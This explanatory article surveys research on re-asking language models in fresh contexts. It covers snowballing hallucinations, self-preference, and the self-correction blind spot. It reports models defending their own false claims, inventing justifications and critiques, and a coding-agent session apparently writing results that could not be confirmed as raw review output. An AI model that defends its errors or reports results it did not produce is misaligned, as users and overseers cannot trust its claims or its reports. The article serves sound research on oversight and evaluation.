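# Asking a language model again in a fresh context, and the bias of models towards their own outputs

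## What is fresh-context re-asking, and what is it meant to settle?

Fresh-context re-asking tests whether a large language model still supports a claim it has made. Large language models are the text-generating programs that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on. They make false claims, and when a user objects, they often defend the claim, sometimes with further false claims. To run the test, someone opens a new conversation that contains none of the old one and asks the same model about the disputed claim without saying who made it. Sometimes the model then rejects the claim it was defending a minute earlier.

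It is less odd than it sounds that a model could do this, because a chat model does not retain a conversation the way a person does.

### What the model has to go on

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The w's are tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the context, which is the sequence so far. To write a reply, the software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the context, and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities using its parameters, billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change during a conversation, so anything specific to one conversation is in its context.

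Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a player tells the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human opponent would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot generates each yes or no to fit the answers already given, without having picked anything. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the new reply will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the chatbot could avoid this by writing the object down in a hidden note. Many current models do write hidden reasoning before they reply, but a hidden note affects later replies only if the software feeds it back to the model.

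A conversation with a language model is a growing document made up of messages, or turns, each assigned to either the user or the assistant. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, explains that the service is stateless, so the programmer sends the full history with every request. In its developer documentation, OpenAI likewise calls each request to its models "independent and stateless", and has programmers rebuild a conversation from alternating user and assistant messages. Both companies now offer ways to store the history on the programmer's behalf, but the model still has to process the old messages, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in a stored chain as input.

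The roles indicate to the model which text is its own, but they are only labels. According to Anthropic, a programmer can write earlier assistant messages by hand, so they need not have come from Claude. A tester can therefore put words the model never produced into an assistant turn, or put the model's own words into a user turn. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, use the term implicit attribution when the position of the text implies who wrote it. Explicit attribution is a statement in the prompt, such as "you wrote this".

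### Cannot, or does not

Suppose a model writes a function with a bug, and when a user says that something is wrong, the model replies that the function is fine. A reader of the exchange can't tell why. Perhaps the model can't find the bug, or perhaps it would find the same bug at once in somebody else's code, but something about the conversation keeps it from doing so here.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asks whether a model that fails to correct an error lacks the necessary knowledge or has it and doesn't use it, and argues that the two explanations call for different fixes. If the knowledge is missing, the developer needs a more capable model. If the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it, better signals in post-training (the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant) or a change to the prompt may be enough. The distinction also matters when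 describing a model that defends its error, since it makes little sense to call the model dishonest if it had no means of detecting the error.

Shanahan and colleagues had already proposed telling such cases apart by behaviour. They distinguish between a model that makes things up, one that gives a falsehood "in good faith" because its parameters encode wrong information, and one that plays a deceptive character. A model that makes things up will give widely varying answers when the user regenerates the reply many times, while one with wrong information will give much the same answer each time. A model playing a deceiver may also answer consistently, but it has to adapt its story to what each listener knows, and asking the same question in different contexts can expose that.

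Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that sells used cars under instructions to mislead buyers. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The chatbot has reason to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so anyone who plays both buyers in separate conversations will catch it lying. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models and said it was unclear how well their account would hold after fine-tuning. Despite that caveat, it is still reasonably useful to ask the same question in different contexts and see whether the answer changes.

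### The test, step by step

Fresh-context re-asking applies that idea to a single claim.

1. Record the claim as the model made it, along with the fact that the model upheld it in the original conversation.
2. Open a fresh context, with none of the earlier messages in it.
3. Present the claim in a user message, name no author, and ask for a verdict.
4. Compare this verdict with the one from the original conversation.

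Telling a model to forget a conversation does not give it a fresh context. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to reset the conversation and ignore the user's earlier preference, but the prompt is the last message in that conversation, so the model still conditions on the whole history. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) uses different prompts for the same conversation and for a fresh context. In the same conversation, the prompt asks the model to set aside the user's claims and answer the original question again. In a fresh context there are no claims to set aside, so the prompt contains only the question and a request to answer independently.

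Starting a new chat does not always give the model a fresh context. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may use information from past conversations in new ones if the relevant setting is on. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes a mode that can leave this information out if the user picks "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message; the "Personalized" version can still draw on memories and custom instructions. Claude's incognito chats do not use its memory of earlier conversations, but Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* confirms that the model can still see the user's styles and personal preferences. A programmer can avoid most of this by sending a single message through the developer interface with nothing else attached.

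A model's endorsement rate is the share of claims it judges correct, and the endorsement gap is its rate in the original conversation minus its rate in a fresh context, for the same claims. Suppose a model upholds 80 of 100 false claims when users object, but only 30 of them in a fresh context. The gap is 50 points, and the model must have upheld at least 50 of the claims in the original conversation and rejected them in the fresh one. The gap is informative here only because the claims are known to be false. Without some ground truth, such as a test suite, a calculation or an answer key, it could just as well come from a model that abandons true claims when it sees them without their supporting context.

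### Asking, checking and grading

Experiments differ in how they put a claim to the model again. The tester can ask the underlying question again, present the claim and ask whether it is true, or paste in the whole answer and ask for a grade. These methods differ in how much of the model's own text goes into the new context.

The appeal of asking again in a fresh context is that nothing the model wrote before can influence the new answer. But if the model gave its false answer straight after the question, the original context and the fresh one are identical at the moment of answering, and the test amounts to pressing "regenerate". If the software always picks the most probable token, the model should make the same error again. The tester learns more from asking again when the original conversation contained something that could have influenced the answer, such as a long argument or an insistent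 user, or when the tester draws many answers and looks at how much they vary.

Checking a claim is a different task from producing it. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* that in September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered "what is 7+8" with 15, but then answered "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false. A mismatch between the two answers therefore doesn't prove that the first was wrong.

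Li and colleagues also saw that a model could agree with itself perfectly, without checking anything, by always replying "correct" when asked for a verdict. They therefore asked the model, at random, for either a right or a wrong answer, and then had the same model check what it had produced. They counted the answer and verdict as consistent only if the model approved an answer it had meant to be right or rejected one it had meant to be wrong. For some tasks they instead offered two options and shuffled the order. *RankAlign* (2025) widens the comparison from the answers a model generated to the full set of candidate answers, since a model used as a checker will be given claims from any source.

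It also matters where the claims come from. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) tests a simple form of claim-checking, in which the model receives a sentence in a single-turn question and classifies it as true or false. (A hallucination is a fluent statement that a model has made up.) But the model wrote the false sentences on request, by rewriting true ones. These errors may be easier for it to spot than ones it makes without being asked to, because it had what it needed to write the true version too.

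When the whole text is graded in a fresh context, the judge sees the claim, the reasons for it, the layout and the wording. In one of their settings, Khullar and colleagues had models write patches for software bugs and then rate how correct the patches were from 0 to 10. They compared ratings given inside the original conversation with a baseline in which the patch appeared in a user turn of a fresh context, with no named author. Some errors are hard to judge without the full text, since a flaw in a long program or proof may not reduce to one sentence. The full text gives the judge more places to find a mistake, but it also presents a bad argument in its most persuasive form and keeps every trace of who wrote it.

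### GPT-4 and the number 9677

The best-known example comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, whether 9677 is prime, which it is. GPT-4 said it is not and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. When they asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said it is not.

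Their procedure closely follows the steps above. When a model said that a number was not prime, they used ChatGPT to extract the factors from its answer. Then, in a new session, they asked the original model about each factor. GPT-4 had factored 9791 as 13 × 751, so one prompt read "Is 9791 divisible by 13? Answer with either Yes or No", and another asked the same about 751. GPT-4 replied "No" both times, contradicting its own factorisation. It did the same for most of the false factorisations it had produced.

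Zhang and colleagues trace the factorisation that the model later rejects to the first word of its answer. A model tends to answer a yes-or-no question before explaining, and a model of this type cannot work out whether a large number is prime in the single step it takes to produce one token. The "No" is therefore close to a guess. Once generated, it stays in the context, and a coherent continuation has to justify it, so the model supplies factors for a number that has none. They call this snowballing. It is a hypothesis about the cause, but it fits the example well and explains how a model can make an elementary mistake that it has the means to avoid.

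In the terms used above, this is claim-checking applied to only one part of the claim. The new session contains two numbers from GPT-4's answer and none of its prose. Asking again whether 9677 is prime would have been a poor test, because the model would have begun its answer with the same word.

If 13 does not divide 9677, as GPT-4 says when asked separately, its factorisation is wrong. But GPT-4 has not taken back its denial that the number is prime, because 9677 could still have other factors. The test also has the reverse of the problem that Li and colleagues worried about. Every number in this set of questions is prime, so "No" is the right reply whenever the tester asks about a proposed factor, and a model with a habit of saying "No" to divisibility questions would do just as well. Mixing in a few true cases, such as whether 13 divides 9672, would guard against that.

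### The judge is the same model

A fresh context removes the old conversation and the assistant label, but the same parameters produce both the claim and the second verdict, so a falsehood learned in training can turn up both times. The model may also be lenient for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Language models that score texts tend to favour their own output, a tendency known as self-preference, and removing the author's name may not prevent this if the style is recognisable. A rejection is therefore stronger evidence than an endorsement. When a model rejects its own claim in a fresh context, it does so despite any self-preference, and the tester can be fairly confident that it had the ability to see the error, as long as it does not reject everything. When it endorses the claim again, it may be unable to see the error, or it may be favouring text that resembles its own. Grading whole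 texts is the most exposed to self-preference, and asking the question again is the least exposed because the fresh context then contains nothing the model wrote.

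## How many of its own errors does a model catch when asked afresh?

The rejected factorisation of 9677 came from a larger 2023 experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues collected more than 2,000 wrong answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. They took the false claim that the model had used to support each answer and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Later experiments, with other models and other kinds of error, have given figures as low as 4%. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in what the testers asked and how they scored the replies.

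### Three sets of 500 questions

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first asks whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and it always is. The second asks whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college. They removed the pairs for which such a senator existed, so the right answer is always no. The third lists twelve one-way flights between cities named by letters and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another, which is never the case. Because the right answer is the same throughout each set, a wrong answer implies a specific false claim. For example, a model that says there was such a senator has to name one to support its answer, and a tester can look the name up.

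ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong. Every wrong answer came with a justification. Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT to extract both the factors and the senators' names, and checked 30 extractions from each set by hand. For the flights, they read the answers themselves and picked out the connections that did not exist.

When asked whether a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 named John P. Hale and claimed that he went to the university's law school after graduating from Bowdoin College. In a new session, it was asked whether Hale's alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania, and it said no, it was Bowdoin. The check failed for Willis Smith, whom GPT-4 had named as a senator from North Carolina who attended Dartmouth. In a new session, it confirmed this and added that he graduated in 1917, but Smith never attended Dartmouth.

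| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims rejected afresh | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims rejected afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 410 | 96.6% | 442 | 94.3% |
| Primes | 339 | 36.9% | 374 | 92.5% |
| Senators | 153 | 68.6% | 435 | 74.3% |

The 67% and 87% are plain averages of the three rows. (The count behind ChatGPT's senator figure is 98 of 153, which is 64%, not the printed 68.6%, so its average should perhaps be 66%.) ChatGPT's results varied widely. It rejected almost every invented flight but little more than a third of its false factorisations. That low figure shows that ChatGPT was not simply answering "No" to every question about divisibility, though GPT-4, at 92.5%, could have been.

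### Why these questions favour detection

Three features of the experiment make a model likely to catch its error. The first is that the models committed to an answer early. GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, ChatGPT's error rate fell from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%, and neither model got any senator questions wrong. So most of the original errors came from answering before reasoning, and the models were able to avoid them. Such errors are close to the ideal case for re-asking. Models that reason before they reply, as many now do, should make far fewer of them.

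The second feature is that the claim is much easier to check than the question was to answer. Deciding whether 9677 is prime takes many divisions, but deciding whether 13 divides it takes one. To check whether there is a flight from city K to city G, the model only has to read the list of twelve flights it was given. The senator questions are different because the model has to rely on what it learned in training, and if training left it with a false association between Smith and Dartmouth, a new session won't remove it. That may be why GPT-4 did worst on this set.

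The third is that somebody else has already found the suspicious part, so the model never has to work out where the mistake is.

Step-by-step reasoning did not eliminate the problem. GPT-4 still made 58 errors with the new prompt, and in a separate session it rejected the false step in 55 of them. On one flight question, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then supplied a third to match. In a separate session it recognized that the third flight was not valid. Zhang and colleagues also tried sampling tokens more randomly, which changed little. The study covered only English question answering with two models.

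### Snowballing in newer models

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied how errors accumulate in long factual answers from three families of open models (Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3) with their reasoning modes off. Claude, with access to web search, split each answer into claims and marked each one as supported or unsupported.

A claim was more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was unsupported. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times as likely in the model with 8 billion. In the larger model, half the claims that followed an unsupported claim were themselves unsupported, against 29% of those that followed a supported one. Chakrabarti used only answers that contained both kinds of claim, to allow for a model getting more things wrong on topics it knows little about. This is only a partial control,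 because one paragraph of an answer can be on a topic the model knows well and another on a topic it doesn't.

Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were writing. The software compared the model's probabilities for the next token with those of a larger model. Where the two diverged strongly, it made the tokens with the most unusual disagreement less likely, while holding the average disagreement constant. Doing this only between one false claim and the next prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. This is better evidence that something in the text between the claims carries the error forward. But because the intervention relies on a larger model, it doesn't show that the smaller model could have avoided the second error on its own.

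The largest Qwen3 model was more accurate than the smallest one throughout. On one benchmark, about 11% of the largest model's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer and somewhat under 30% at the end, while the smallest model began at 63% and got worse. The relative deterioration over the course of an answer grows with model size, but it looks large partly because the starting rate is so low.

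A common way to detect a made-up claim is to measure how much its meaning varies when the model regenerates it. Chakrabarti found that this signal was 28% to 34% weaker on false claims that came straight after another false claim than on the first false claim in an answer. There were also nearly four times as many of these later false claims as first ones. This is a reason to take a claim out of its answer before checking it, although the finding doesn't tell us how many of those claims the model would reject.

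### Errors a model made without prompting

The lowest figures come from Tsui. Most of that work uses planted errors, but one check uses on-policy errors, which the tested model had made itself. Tsui took these from two existing collections of mathematics and factual questions, and tested three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tsui put the question and the model's wrong answer in a user turn, and the model replied.

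The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B had both the highest rate, 10.8% on factual questions, and the lowest, 4.3% on one of the sets of maths problems. The samples are small, between 76 and 274 errors each, and the margins of error are often about half the figure or more. There is no original rate to compare with, because the collections contain only errors that the model had left uncorrected, so its score in its own turn is zero by construction.

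Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. The model may have been unable to catch the rest, or it may have been able to and still missed them in this setting.

The 87% and 4% figures come from experiments that differ in nearly every important respect. Zhang and colleagues asked the model a yes-or-no question about one claim, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. In Tsui's published examples of the format, the user's turn contains a question followed by a wrong solution, with no request to check anything, and the model scores only if it reaches the correct final answer.

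The kinds of error also differ. Many of the wrong answers in Tsui's collections were reached by models that had worked through the problem, which selects for problems the model finds hard. The same Llama model corrected about 65% of errors planted in simple maths solutions when they appeared in a user's turn. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the low scores. When Tsui removed the two hardest sources of problems from one collection, the scores rose only from 6–10% to 10–13%. GPT-4 is also much more capable than any of these three models, and nobody has run both procedures on the same model and the same errors, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributes.

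### Noticing an error and fixing it

A later experiment shows how much the scoring matters, because it records both whether a model noticed a wrong answer and whether the answer got fixed. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model, solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers, and it got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution and wrote a critique, and Gemini revised each rejected solution once. The reviewer was either Gemini again, gpt-oss-20b (an open model from OpenAI) or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

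"Self-review" here seems to mean something close to asking again in a fresh context, though the term often means a model looking back over its own conversation. Tanveer used one prompt template for reviewers and describes their input as the problem and the last 2,000 characters of the solution. By that description, Gemini reviewed its own work as any other reviewer would, without seeing the conversation that produced it.

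Gemini rejected 41 of its 48 wrong answers, or 85%. By that measure, it caught its errors about as often as GPT-4 did in 2023, and on harder problems. But only 9 of the 48 wrong answers (19%) ended up correct. Of the other rejected answers, 23 turned into a different wrong answer and 9 stayed unchanged. Counting only corrected answers, as Tsui did, would have given a far lower figure for the same model on the same problems. The comparison isn't exact, since Tanveer's pipeline separates the review from the revision.

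Gemini also rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers, or 35%. That makes the 85% look much less impressive. A reviewer that rejected a third of everything at random would have rejected 16 or 17 of the wrong answers without seeing anything wrong with them. Of Gemini's 59 rejections, 41 were deserved, which is 69%, and of the 41 answers it accepted, 34 were correct, which is 83%. So an acceptance from this reviewer told a tester more about whether the answer was right than a rejection did. (How to control for rejected true claims is a matter for the section on running the test.)

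Some of the critiques were made up. On one problem, Gemini had correctly answered 17. When reviewing that answer, it claimed the reasoning was flawed and cited the nine-point circle, a standard construction in triangle geometry, to argue that the number had to be smaller. It then revised the answer to 7. Such objections did limited damage because Gemini usually ignored them when revising. Of the 18 correct answers it wrongly rejected, 15 stayed the same after revision and three became wrong. Tanveer points out that Gemini would look like a careful reviewer if judged only by the number of damaged answers.

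The reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, was more conservative. It rejected 27 of the 48 wrong answers and only one of the correct ones. With its reviews, accuracy rose from 52% to 64%, a statistically significant gain, and no correct answers were lost. With self-review, accuracy rose to 58%, which could be chance (p = 0.146). Llama rejected two answers and changed nothing.

These results don't quite show that a different model reviews an answer better than the model that wrote it. The difference between 64% and 58% is not significant (p = 0.238), as Tanveer acknowledges, and with only one useful outside reviewer, we can't tell whether its advantage comes from belonging to another family or from being a better reviewer in general. In addition, a usage limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, which were counted as acceptances. Tanveer notes that this can only have lowered the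 share of errors it caught. It can also only have lowered the number of correct answers it rejected, so the outside reviewer may be a little less precise than it looks. The difference in false rejections, 18 against 1, is probably too large to come from this alone.

### Reviewing whole documents

In all these experiments the model checked a short claim or the solution to a single problem. People more often want a model to check a program or a report, which may contain several mistakes in unknown places. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with 30 documents written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. For example, a weekend test in one function caught Sundays but not Saturdays, and one script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created.

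Claude then reviewed each document under four conditions. In the first, it worked in the session that had produced the document, with the full history in view. In the second, it reviewed the document again in that session, with its first review also in view. The third used a fresh session that also contained the original request, and the fourth used a fresh session with only the document and a standard prompt. Song ran each condition three times.

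A program matched Claude's findings to the planted errors by location and wording. Precision is the share of findings that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors that Claude found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. All figures are percentages.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, document only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
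| Fresh session, document and original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

Claude missed between 72% and 78% of the planted errors, whichever way it reviewed the documents. Even in a fresh session, it found only 40% of the errors that Song classed as critical. It did best on wrong facts, finding about half of them, and worst on errors that would show up only in the setting where someone used the document. The matching program may have wrongly counted some errors as missed. The measured precision is probably too low as well, because Claude had written the documents, and the program counted any real but unplanted mistake it found in them as a false alarm.

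The first version of Song's paper reported that a fresh session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking was the same in all three runs. The revised version withdraws both claims. The original statistical tests used only the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2. In the second run it scored 25.0, behind the single same-session review at 28.6. In the third, the fresh session with the original request scored highest.

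The study's records were also a problem. Song ran the reviews through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and the session that launched them also wrote up their results without keeping the raw output. For the third run of the single same-session review, 92% of the descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. Song could not confirm that they were unedited output from a review, and excluded that run, which had the lowest score for same-session review (an F1 of 19.4). With the run included, the fresh session is significantly better than every alternative. Without it, the fresh session is significantly better only than the second same-session review (p = 0.004), and its lead over the single same-session review is not significant (p = 0.26). Song describes the remaining runs as unverified, so they could have the same problem.

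The remaining evidence compares a second review in the same session with a review in a fresh one. The same-session review did worse, and its precision was lower than that of the first review. This comparison is flawed too, because Claude reviewed the Korean documents in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh ones. Working in English may have helped it, but the matching program compared its findings with Korean descriptions, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores.

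Tests with planted errors may also understate how much a fresh session helps. In the snowballing experiments, the text around a false claim led the model to make more false claims in support of it. A planted error probably has no such support, since Claude never argued for it. A fresh session therefore has less to remove from the conversation.

Song's paper includes a small case with naturally occurring errors, but no comparison group. Claude had helped draft the paper, and a separate session found 15 errors in the draft, including two critical mismatches between the abstract and the tables. Another session, which focused on the references, found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of 15 entries, all of which the first reviewer had missed. The first published version still credited Tsui with figures that Song could not find in the cited paper when checking for the revision.

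### Separate sessions as a working habit

Many developers separate writing from reviewing anyway. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code advises them to review code in a separate session from the one that wrote it, though this guidance does not measure how many errors the second session will find. Song puts a fresh review at about 5,000 tokens, against 50,000 or more for a typical writing session, and recommends one before a developer commits generated code. The experiment supports moving to a new session when a developer has already asked for one review in the original session and wants another, but it does not show that a new session is better for a single review.

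## Why does a model leave an error in its own turn that it would correct in a user's?

Song's fresh sessions differed from the original ones in several ways, so the comparison couldn't show which difference mattered. In Self-Correction Bench, Tsui tried to change as little as possible. The benchmark gives a model the same wrong answer twice, once in the assistant's turn and once in the user's, and counts how often the model still reaches the right answer.

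### The same error in two places

Tsui planted errors in the assistant's turn by prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue from there. In the simplest example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the reply begins "The answer is 3." The model adds nothing and ends its turn. In the other condition, "The answer is 3." comes at the end of the user's message, and the model objects in its reply that the answer is 2. The two conditions differ only in whether the marker that opens the assistant's turn comes before or after the wrong answer.

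Tsui calls the error internal when it is in the assistant's turn and external when it is in the user's. The measure of the difference between them is the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on internal errors ÷ accuracy on external errors)

Accuracy here is the share of problems on which the model reaches the correct final answer despite the error. If a model's accuracy is 20% on internal errors and 60% on external ones, its blind spot is 1 − 0.20/0.60, or 0.67. The score is 0 if the model does equally well on both, 1 if it never recovers from internal errors, and negative if it does better on internal errors.

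Because the measure is a ratio, it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Accuracies of 2% and 6% would also give 0.67. The difference in percentage points, which is how the endorsement gap is measured, would be 4 points here and 40 in the earlier case. This matters for weak models. On the hardest of the three datasets, Llama-3.1-8B has a blind spot of 0.89, but it recovered from only 18% of the errors even when they were in the user's turn.

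The first dataset, SCLI5 (short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5"), pairs trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A or which of two numbers is larger, with answers that are off by one or the wrong way round. For GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into a correct multi-step solution to a school maths problem, and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the faulty reasoning to confirm that it led to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC uses harder maths problems and real mistakes made by a language model other than the one being tested.

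The main experiment used 14 open models that answer without long reasoning, because most closed models don't let a tester write into the assistant's turn. These are their average accuracies, with a last column for an intervention described below:

| Dataset | Problems | Error in assistant's turn | Error in user's turn | Error in assistant's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
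| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% but varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with their reasoning modes off, recovered from fewer than 1%. The average was similar, 62.8%, when Tsui gave four of the models logic puzzles and questions about tracking shuffled objects.

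Two Claude models that did allow prefilling had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's blind spot was largest on the easiest dataset, where it answered 99.7% of the questions correctly when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% when the error was in its own. A lack of knowledge is very unlikely to explain this gap on questions as simple as 1 + 1.

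Correcting an external error differs somewhat from judging a claim in a fresh context. Only the final answer counts, so a model can succeed by solving the problem again without judging the solution it was given. The internal condition also differs from a dispute with a user, because nobody objects to the model's answer. It measures whether a model that has just given a complete answer will go on to correct it unprompted.

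### Few corrections in the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used in post-training. The people who write and rate these examples prefer polished replies without mistakes, and AI-generated examples reflect the same preference. A model trained on them rarely encounters a reply that contains a mistake followed by its correction.

To check this, Tsui counted correction markers, words such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm", in eight training datasets. In each of the five datasets of ordinary assistant replies, the median example contained none and the 95th percentile was 1. In two large collections of output from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. These counts exaggerate the contrast somewhat, since reasoning traces are much longer and "but" often corrects nothing. The models' own replies show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with 179.5% more markers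 after external errors than after internal ones on GSM8K-SC and 73.6% more on PRM800K-SC.

Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 traces from one of the reasoning collections. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%, from about 0.90 to 0.22. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, yet the model improved on maths problems, so the traces probably taught it to recheck its work in general.

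Part of this drop occurs because the fine-tuned model did worse on external errors in two of the datasets, which shrinks the blind spot even if self-correction stays the same. Measured against the original external accuracies, the new blind spot would be 0.22 instead of 0.09 on SCLI5 and 0.44 instead of 0.35 on GSM8K-SC. Most of the improvement is still real, because accuracy on internal errors in GSM8K-SC rose from 2% to 36%. It is less certain that corrections caused the improvement. Reasoning traces also teach a model to work at length and to rule out options one by one, and either could help it recover from a planted error.

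### Adding the word "Wait"

If models can correct their own errors but seldom do, a suitable word might prompt them to do so without any training. Tsui appended "Wait" to the planted error in the assistant's turn and let the model continue, which cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. The idea came from reasoning models, which often produce such words by themselves. QwQ-32B, for example, began with "Wait" 72.5% of the time after a planted error in GSM8K-SC.

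This is strong evidence that the models could have corrected many of these errors, but weaker evidence that "Wait" makes a model a better judge of its own work, because Tsui added it only after wrong answers. Half of the SCLI5 questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so a model that switches its answer will get them right. A model that doubted everything after "Wait" would do well on this benchmark but badly in use. This is a realistic worry, since Tanveer's reviewer rejected 35% of correct answers.

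Prompts of this kind also differ in how much they reveal about whether there is an error. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) lists phrases to place after a wrong step when building training examples, from "Let's pause and consider what we know so far" to "The previous step is incorrect." "Wait" falls in between, since it doesn't state that there is an error but often comes before such a statement in ordinary text.

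### Models that reason at length

The 64.5% average applies to models that don't reason at length before answering. Tsui ran the same test on reasoning models and found that their blind spot was small, and negative for some. Qwen3-32B can run with reasoning on or off. Averaged over the three datasets, it recovered from 4.5% of internal errors with reasoning off, 79.3% with reasoning off and "Wait" appended, and 89.4% with reasoning on. The parameters were the same each time, so the low score can't be due to missing knowledge.

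*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts errors into the models' reasoning, and the models often still reach a correct final answer. They may do this by solving the problem again, without pointing out the error.

### A direction for the assistant's turn

Tsui also looked for the effect inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For every token it processes, a model computes long lists of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each planted error in both conditions and averaged the difference:

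d = (1/N) Σ (h_internal − h_external)

Here h is the list of activations and N is the number of problems. The direction d separates errors in the assistant's turn from the same errors in the user's turn. Tsui computed d on each dataset, and the resulting directions were much more similar than chance would predict, which suggests that d reflects the role rather than the particular problems.

If d is part of the cause, removing it should make the model behave as if the error were external. Tsui tested this by subtracting multiples of d from the activations at one layer while the model processed an internal error, leaving the text unchanged. On GSM8K-SC, Llama's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 25.8% when Tsui subtracted three times d, and to 31.4% at five times. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left accuracy at 1.9% and 2.8%, and adding d reduced it to around zero. The direction from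 GSM8K-SC also mostly worked on the other two datasets.

This is good evidence that the role label affects correction through something in the model's internal processing. But the steered Llama still corrected fewer than half as many errors as it did when they were in the user's turn, where it corrected 65.2%. Stronger steering sometimes lowered accuracy. On SCLI5, Llama's accuracy peaked at 48.6% and then fell to 27.3%. Both models are small, and nobody has repeated the experiment on a large one.

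Tsui found that "Wait" moved the activations along d by less than a tenth of d in both models, yet accuracy rose substantially. So even if the role accounts for some of the missing corrections, "Wait" seems to trigger them in another way.

### An attempt at a theory

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) try to derive the blind spot mathematically in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat generation as a series of steps, each of which updates a hidden state h, the model's internal representation. The matrix Jₜ describes how a small change in one hidden state alters the next. Multiplying these matrices over T steps gives a matrix F, which describes the effect of a small change after T steps.

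The key quantity is the spectral radius of F, written ρ, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. If F is applied over and over, disturbances can grow when ρ is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. Petrova and Vejsiu assume that the matrices Jₜ are bounded in size, that each hidden state is the previous one plus an update, and that the largest eigenvalue occurs only once. From this they claim to prove two things:

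1. A model has a blind spot if and only if ρ ≥ 1.
2. A marker such as "Wait" triggers correction if and only if κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where κ measures how strongly the marker disturbs the hidden state. With ρ = 0.8, for example, κ would have to exceed 0.11.

They add a condition under which reinforcement learning (training by reward) can teach a model to correct itself, and argue that the same rule applies to models that generate images and video.

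The algebra about growing and shrinking disturbances is standard, but the conclusions about self-correction don't follow from it. The proof of the first claim treats an internal error as a disturbance to the hidden state and an external error as text in the prompt. In Tsui's experiment both are text, so the proof assumes the difference it is supposed to explain. It also includes the claim that a model can detect an error whose effect fades but not one whose effect grows, though the opposite seems at least as plausible.

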